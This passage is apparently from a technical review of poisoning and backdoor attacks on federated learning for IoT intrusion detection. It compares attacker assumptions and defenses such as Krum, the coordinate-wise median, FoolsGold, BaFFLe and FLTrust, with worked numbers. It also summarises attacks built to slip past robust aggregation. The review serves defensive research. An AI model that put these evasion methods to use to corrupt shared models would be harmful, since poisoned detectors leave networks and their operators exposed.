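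The federated results for individual classes are harder to interpret. With seven attackers and IID data, recall for normal traffic was still 100%, although the attackers had targeted that class. Recall fell from 95% to 1% for backdoor attacks and from 100% to 0% for floods that use the ICMP protocol. With non-IID data, recall for normal traffic was 23%. These results seem to come from the end of training. If so, they depend on the round at which training stopped as much as the accuracies do.

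### The assumptions behind seven attackers

Ferrag and colleagues assume powerful attackers who can access the models on the edge server, identify the clients that contribute most and knock honest clients offline by flooding them with traffic. They found severe damage when attackers controlled more than 51% of the clients. They report no separate test of the flooding, so its contribution to the damage is unknown.

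An attacker who can change the global model on the server doesn't need to capture seven clients and poison their data. If the attacker can only read the model there, capturing clients is still useful, but any one of them would receive the model from the server anyway.

*WeiDetect* sets stricter limits on attackers, who can change training data on at most a third of the clients and can't access the server's aggregation or interfere with local training. Ferrag's case of three attackers among ten clients is within the one-third limit, but his case of seven is not. That limit wouldn't protect plain averaging from model poisoning, since one client sending −19 is enough to reverse the average.

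### How many clients can an attacker control?

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue that most poisoning research assumes far too many malicious clients. Earlier studies of attacks that reduce overall accuracy typically assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. For Google's Gboard keyboard, which has about a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.1% realistic for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, so they had experience with real deployments but also an interest in the reputation of federated learning.

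Part of their argument is that an attack would be expensive. An attacker would have to buy devices for about $25 each and unlock them, or else rent or build a botnet (a network of hijacked devices). Buying 0.01% of a billion devices would cost about $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and keep up with changes in the app. Criminals with that much access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware.

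Randomly selecting clients also protects large systems. If the server picks 50 clients per round and one in 10,000 is malicious, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. In the other rounds, updates from honest clients can undo the damage. In Ferrag's experiment, attackers supplied most of the updates in every round.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these smaller percentages with plain averaging. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning by 0.01% reduced it to 82.9%. On a dataset of shopping records, model poisoning by 0.01% of clients caused a larger fall, from 85.4% to 76.4%. The researchers call plain averaging "highly robust", but a nine-point loss is serious when only one client in 10,000 is malicious.

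Their measure of damage is also lenient, because it uses the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. By this measure, Ferrag's seven attackers reduced accuracy by only 0.2 points with non-IID data and 8.5 points with IID data. The measure would be reasonable if the operator saved every version of the model and had trustworthy data for choosing the best one. Otherwise, the operator might deploy a less accurate version.

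Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, allow for more attackers, between 1% and 10%, but agree that common test conditions often exaggerate the danger. They calculate that if a system picks 10 of its 100 clients at random each round, an attacker would need to control 71 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a given round. When they tested attacks with random selection, uneven data and unreliable devices, the results became less stable and varied more between datasets.

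They recommend averaging results over the last 10% of rounds and reporting how much they vary. Ferrag's experiment ran for only 10 rounds, so the last 10% is a single round and there is nothing to average. But they also found that plain averaging is still common, and they list a defense against poisoning for only three of the 14 federated learning platforms and simulators they cover. The undefended server in Ferrag's experiment is therefore realistic, even if the seven attackers are not.

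Fake clients could make a large attack much easier. *XFED* (2026) puts the share needed for a successful attack at around 20%, or 200,000 devices in a system of a million. But an attacker can run many clients on emulators or virtual machines instead of hijacking real devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that operators prevent such Sybil attacks by checking that each client is genuine. Their low percentages don't apply to a system without those checks.

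They don't apply well to a small group of gateways, either. With ten clients, an attacker who captures one controls 10% of them, a hundred times the limit for data poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues treat small federations separately, arguing that model poisoning is unlikely there because the clients are organizations such as banks and hospitals, with contracts and professional IT staff. Gateways in homes or small factories may have neither.

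### Capturing cheap devices in bulk

IoT devices of the same model usually run the same software, so one flaw can expose them all. If 30% of the clients in a smart building are identical cameras, an attacker who hijacks one may be able to hijack all of them. Security updates may be rare, and an owner may never notice that a camera or meter has been hijacked.

A manufacturer can sell devices that are already compromised. The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026) describes a backdoor in more than 1.3 million Android devices, mostly TV boxes. The backdoor also turned up in telehealth devices and digital signs. Google said it was highly confident that the manufacturer, Videostrong, had installed the backdoor deliberately and sold access to criminals. The botnet's operators could run commands and install software without the owners' knowledge, which is the kind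 of access model poisoning requires.

Even in a federated system with a billion clients, 1.3 million compromised devices would make up 0.13% of the total. That is slightly more than Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for data poisoning and 13 times their limit for model poisoning. But the devices weren't known to be federated learning clients. The criminals used them for advertising fraud and to route other people's internet traffic, which supports the argument that botnets have more profitable uses than poisoning models.

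Pogorelec (2026) reported in December, in *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks*, that routers and cameras were the targets of more than 93% of such attacks. Attackers were still trying to exploit a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys equipment. A captured router is particularly useful for poisoning because it can send false updates and block updates from honest devices behind it.

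## Defenses against corrupted updates

In their 2023 survey, Ferrag and colleagues sort defenses by when they act. Training-phase defenses try to keep corrupted data and updates out of the model. Post-training defenses check that nobody has altered the finished model, and inference-phase defenses limit what it reveals about its training data. The boundaries are loose. For example, PEFL is in the inference group although it encrypts updates during training.

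Most of the defenses belong to the training phase, with separate groups for poisoning, backdoor, Byzantine, Sybil and combined attacks. Dropping attacks and adversarial examples have no group, although both are among the survey's eight attack categories.

### Krum

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single Byzantine client can defeat any rule that adds up the updates with fixed weights, including federated averaging, because it can cancel out the other clients' updates and produce whatever result it wants.

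If the server instead chooses the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, two attackers can defeat it by working together. Suppose eight of ten clients send +1, one attacker sends −89 and the other sends −9. The average of all ten is −9, and the average of a set of numbers is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server chooses −9.

Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, ignores distant updates. If the server expects at most f Byzantine clients among n, it gives each update V_i this score:

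s(i) = Σ ‖V_i − V_j‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates V_j closest to V_i

The update with the lowest score becomes the result. Here f is 2, so six neighbors count toward each update's score. An honest update has six identical neighbors and scores 0, while the update of −9 scores 600.

Suppose seven honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and three attackers send −19. The plain average is −5. Krum, with f = 3, compares each update with its five nearest neighbors. An update of 1.0 scores 0.06 and one of −19 scores about 1,188, so Krum returns 1.0, which has the lowest score. Each attacker has only two accomplices, so at least three of its five neighbors must be honest, and Krum will select its update only if it is close to what honest clients send.

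Krum's guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of attackers. With ten clients, it covers at most three attackers, fewer than the seven in Ferrag's experiment. If seven poisoned updates were identical, each would score 0, the best possible score, because Krum scores an update by its distance from its nearest neighbors.

The proof also assumes that honest updates come from the same distribution and vary little compared with the length of the true gradient. With three attackers among ten clients, the typical deviation can be at most about 11% of that length. The honest updates in the example deviate by about 12%, so they don't meet the condition, even though Krum works well on them. The condition gets harder to meet as training converges, because the gradient shrinks.

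Ferrag and colleagues describe Krum differently, as a rule that eliminates the vectors farthest from the average. That rule would be much weaker. In the example with −89 and −9, removing the two farthest updates would eliminate −89 and one honest update but keep −9. They also write that Krum works against up to 33% of clients. The limit of the guarantee is 30% for ten clients and approaches half as the number of clients grows; 33% may be the share in one of the original tests. Blanchard and colleagues give the limit of one half in a short conference summary, *Brief Announcement*.

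Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) show in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that an aggregation rule relying only on the updates can be robust only if fewer than half of the participants are attackers (n > 2f, for n participants and f attackers). *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a small change to Krum's scoring that reaches this limit, so the modified rule tolerates four attackers among ten participants.

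Krum also wastes information, because it discards every update but one. Multi-Krum averages several of the best-scoring updates instead, and practitioners usually prefer it, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles and colleagues gave one. They measure the squared error of the result as a multiple of the variance among honest updates, so attackers can cause more error when honest clients' updates differ more. When three of ten clients are attackers, no rule can guarantee a multiple below 0.75. If Multi-Krum averages seven updates, its worst-case multiple is between 3 and about 7.8.

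### The median

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each weight separately. When three attackers send −19, the middle two of the ten values are 0.9 and 1.0, so the median is 0.95. It would still be 0.95 if the attackers sent minus a million. The trimmed mean removes the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Removing three from each end gives 0.925.

With five attackers, one of the two middle values is theirs, and they can move the median as far as they like. The median can also fail when most clients are honest. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median is −0.1, so the model moves the wrong way. This can happen whenever the honest updates differ by more than their average, as they often do late in training.

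### When honest clients disagree

Non-IID data cause the same problem earlier in training. Suppose the seven honest updates are −1, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. Their average is still 1, but now three attackers only need to copy the client that sent −1. The four identical updates each score 3.25, the lowest score, so Krum returns −1 and the model gets worse. The median is 0.25, which is at least in the right direction.

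Tests with real models show a similar pattern. In *FedStrategist* (2025), Krum failed completely when five of 20 clients were malicious and the clients' data differed strongly, and no fixed rule was best in every setting. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) compared two rules with 15% of clients compromised, and found that Multi-Krum protected better when the data were nearly IID and the trimmed mean when they were strongly non-IID. Most of this evidence comes from images, but *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports the same tension between robustness and non-IID clients with engine data.

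In intrusion detection, a rule that discards outlying updates could do the same damage as a dropping attack if a discarded update comes from the only client that has seen a new kind of intrusion.

One remedy is to make the updates more alike before comparing them. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing defenses, includes several such methods. In bucketing, the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups, and applies a robust rule to the averages. But one attacker corrupts its whole group's average. If ten clients form five pairs, Krum's condition must hold for five inputs, which allows only one attacker.

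Attackers can also design their updates to defeat a particular aggregation rule. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, estimated which way each weight would move without an attack, then pushed it the opposite way as far as they could while Krum still chose their update. On MNIST, this raised the error rate under Krum from 11% to 75%. Ordinary label flipping did much less damage, so a defense that stops label flipping may still fail against an attacker who knows how the defense works. A later attack in *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) uses feedback from the aggregation process to adjust how it disguises its updates. It raised attack success by an average of 47% against nine robust rules.

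### Looking for suspicious similarity

FoolsGold, by Fung and colleagues, is designed for Sybil attacks. Krum trusts updates that have close neighbors, whereas FoolsGold distrusts clients that are too much alike. It assumes that Sybils share a goal and therefore push the model in similar directions, while honest clients with non-IID data push in different ones. The server adds up each client's updates over many rounds and compares the totals by the cosine of the angle between them:

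cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Two Sybils with update totals of (3, 1) and (6, 2) have a cosine similarity of 1, so FoolsGold sharply reduces their influence. Two honest clients with totals of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, so they keep their influence.

Because FoolsGold doesn't look for a majority, Ferrag and colleagues report that it can work even when Sybils outnumber honest clients, if the server combines it with other methods such as Multi-Krum. However, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, list it as needing an honest majority.

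FoolsGold looks for clients that send similar updates, so it may miss a lone attacker. In IoT networks, it is also likely to mistake honest clients for Sybils, since identical cameras in the same building may record similar traffic. The server also needs a history for each client, which is hard to build in a large system that selects different clients each round.

### Testing the model

Another approach tests how updates affect the model's behavior rather than inspecting the updates themselves. In BaFFLe, by Andreina and colleagues, selected clients compare the new global model with earlier ones on their own data. If its errors change unexpectedly, the clients vote to reject it. According to the survey, BaFFLe detected 100% of backdoors with a false-positive rate below 5% on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST.

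If that rate applies to each round, a run of 50 rounds could lose two or three good updates. The clients can also notice errors only on the kinds of data they have, so a backdoor that hides one rare intrusion may pass if none of the testers has recorded that intrusion. Malicious testers can also report false results.

The server can test client models itself if it has some trustworthy data. Fang and colleagues tried removing client models that increased the error or the loss on such data. The loss-based version worked against their attack on the trimmed mean but not against their attack on Krum.

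In FLTrust, the server trains on a small clean dataset and weights each client's update by its cosine similarity to the server's own, ignoring any with a negative cosine. It also rescales the updates to the same length. If the server's update is +1, seven attackers sending −1 have no influence, and the three honest clients decide the result. The n > 2f limit doesn't apply because the server has information besides the clients' updates. However, a clean dataset that omits the newest attacks could lead the server to ignore the clients that have seen them. *GuardFed* (2025) describes a broader shift towards this kind of evaluation, because comparing clients' updates with each other works poorly on non-IID data.

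Ferrag and colleagues also report that a method by Xie and colleagues reached 95% accuracy with 75% of clients compromised. The method, inspired by the immune system, identifies harmful updates, reduces their weight and remembers them. Since attackers are in the majority, it must get some information from elsewhere or depend on a weakness in the attacks. The tests used two image and two text datasets, and Ferrag and colleagues don't specify which one the 95% refers to. That accuracy would be impressive on CIFAR-10 but unremarkable on MNIST, where simple models do better without an attack.

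### Reputations and records

Reputation schemes score clients by their past behavior. A common formula, based on the beta distribution, gives a client with g good rounds and b bad ones a score of (g + 1)/(g + b + 2). A client with eight good rounds and two bad ones scores 0.75, and a new client scores 0.5. The server can then exclude clients with low scores or give their updates less weight.

Uprety and Rawat used a beta-based reputation scheme on MNIST. According to the survey, accuracy rose from 88% to 93% over 100 rounds once the server had removed the attackers. But the formula doesn't determine which rounds were good, so the scheme still needs another way to test the updates. An attacker can also behave well until its score is high. In an IoT network, an attacker that hijacks a camera may not have to wait, because it takes over the reputation the camera has already earned.

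Some systems store updates or models on a blockchain, a shared record that is difficult to change. Others store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one weight in a model changes its ordinary cryptographic hash. Unal and colleagues record fuzzy hashes of models on a blockchain, and VAMP, by Stokes and colleagues, protects datasets and training software with SHA-2 hashes.

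These records can show that an intruder altered the global model on the server, a risk that Ferrag raised in 2021, but not that the model was good in the first place. If a malicious client sends −19, its hash proves only that the server received −19. A record of who sent it still lets the operator trace the damage and return to an earlier model.

### Why the results don't produce a ranking

The figures in the survey look comparable, but they come from very different tests:

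| Defense | Reported result | Data | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaFFLe | 100% detection, under 5% false positives | CIFAR-10, FEMNIST | Backdoors |
| Immune-inspired method | 95% accuracy with 75% of clients compromised | Two image and two text datasets | Several kinds of poisoning |
| Beta-based reputation | Accuracy up from 88% to 93% | MNIST | Poisoning |

Detection rate and accuracy are different measures, and a defense's results cover only the attacks it was tested against. Of the 19 defenses in the survey's main comparison, 17 were tested on image classification. Only FoolsGold's tests included records of network attacks. Elsewhere the survey mentions SecFedNIDS, a defense built for federated intrusion detection, which raised accuracy under poisoning by up to 48% on traffic data. This finding is more relevant to IoT operators, but it is a single result from one dataset.

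Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, found similar problems in 50 leading papers. About 30% used only MNIST, a dataset so easy that models often withstand poisoning without any defense. About half used IID data, and 40% used simple attacks such as label flipping or random noise. Only 4% measured how well the model worked for individual clients, so the rest could miss a defense that made the model worse for clients with unusual data.

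Shared benchmarks remove some of these differences. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defenses, using two datasets, two training algorithms and both IID and non-IID data, for 2,040 settings in total. But both datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, contain images, so the results don't show which defense is best for network traffic. They also list ten of the 17 defenses as designed for IID data only. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) still calls for defenses with known breaking points when honest clients differ, and for tests that vary how often attackers take part.

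### Inspecting updates that the server can't see

With secure aggregation, the server in the example with three attackers could recover only the sum of the updates, −50, not which client sent −19. Krum, the median and FoolsGold cannot work on the sum alone, because Krum needs the distances between individual updates, the median needs every client's value for each weight, and FoolsGold needs each client's history.

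Surveys often recommend protection against both poisoning and inference. In *Towards Resilient Federated Learning in CyberEdge Networks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose Krum and medians against poisoning, and encryption and differential privacy against inference. Even differential privacy, which doesn't hide who sent what, makes updates harder to compare because the added noise increases the variation among honest ones.

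BaFFLe avoids most of the conflict because its clients test only the combined model. They can reject a bad round but can't tell which client corrupted it. Another compromise is to reveal the summed updates of small groups of clients and compare those sums. As with bucketing, one attacker then corrupts a whole group's sum, and smaller groups give each client less privacy.

In Biscotti, by Shayan and colleagues, randomly chosen committees of clients add noise to the updates, check them and aggregate them securely. A client's chance of selection depends on its stake, which it earns through useful contributions, so creating many fake clients doesn't help an attacker much. Ferrag and colleagues report that committees of 26 withstood an opponent with 30% of the stake. RAPFDL, another system in the survey, combines homomorphic encryption with reputation points.

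A server can also compare updates while they stay encrypted, but the work grows quickly with the number of clients. Krum compares every pair of clients, so ten clients require 45 comparisons and a thousand require 499,500. For a model with a million weights, each comparison involves a million squared differences. A server can easily do this for ten clients with unencrypted numbers, but encrypted arithmetic is far slower. It takes less computation for each client to prove cryptographically that its hidden update is below a size limit. This would stop an update of −19 but not one of −1, and every device would have to compute a new proof each round.

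The survey gives little evidence about the resources such protection needs on small devices. Liu and colleagues ran a blockchain-based system on a Raspberry Pi 4 and reached 98.96% accuracy on MNIST, but accuracy does not measure battery use or delay. A Raspberry Pi also has far more memory and power than a typical sensor.

### The survey's steps and Ferrag's own experiment

Ferrag and colleagues recommend nine steps for developing a defense. Researchers should define the network and its technologies, choose a learning mode, identify the attacks and describe the attacker's goal, strategy and choice of clients. They should then select a defense, a dataset and an IID or non-IID data distribution. Finally, they should measure accuracy, precision, recall and attack rate, and study how the protected system scales and works with other systems.

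This checklist is sensible for describing an experiment but less useful for finding out whether a defense works. It doesn't require an attack designed to defeat the defense, repeated runs, separate results for each client, or a check that the defense is compatible with secure aggregation.

The 2023 poisoning experiment follows the descriptive steps well, from the attacker's goal to the choice of data. Ferrag and colleagues also report all four measures, with the attack rate defined as the proportional fall in recall:

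attack rate = 1 − (recall with poisoning / recall without poisoning)

Ferrag and his coauthors tested no defenses, leaving that to future work. They also did not study scaling. Their settings list 100 IoT clients, but the accuracy results cover only ten clients at a time.

The experiment is therefore a baseline for testing defenses. Krum and the median are designed to tolerate as many as three attackers in a setup of this size, so rerunning the three-attacker case with those rules would show whether they prevent the sudden falls in accuracy and whether they also discard useful updates from honest clients. Neither rule has any guarantee against seven attackers, so a fair test of that case would need a defense such as FLTrust and a clean set of traffic records that the attackers couldn't tamper with.
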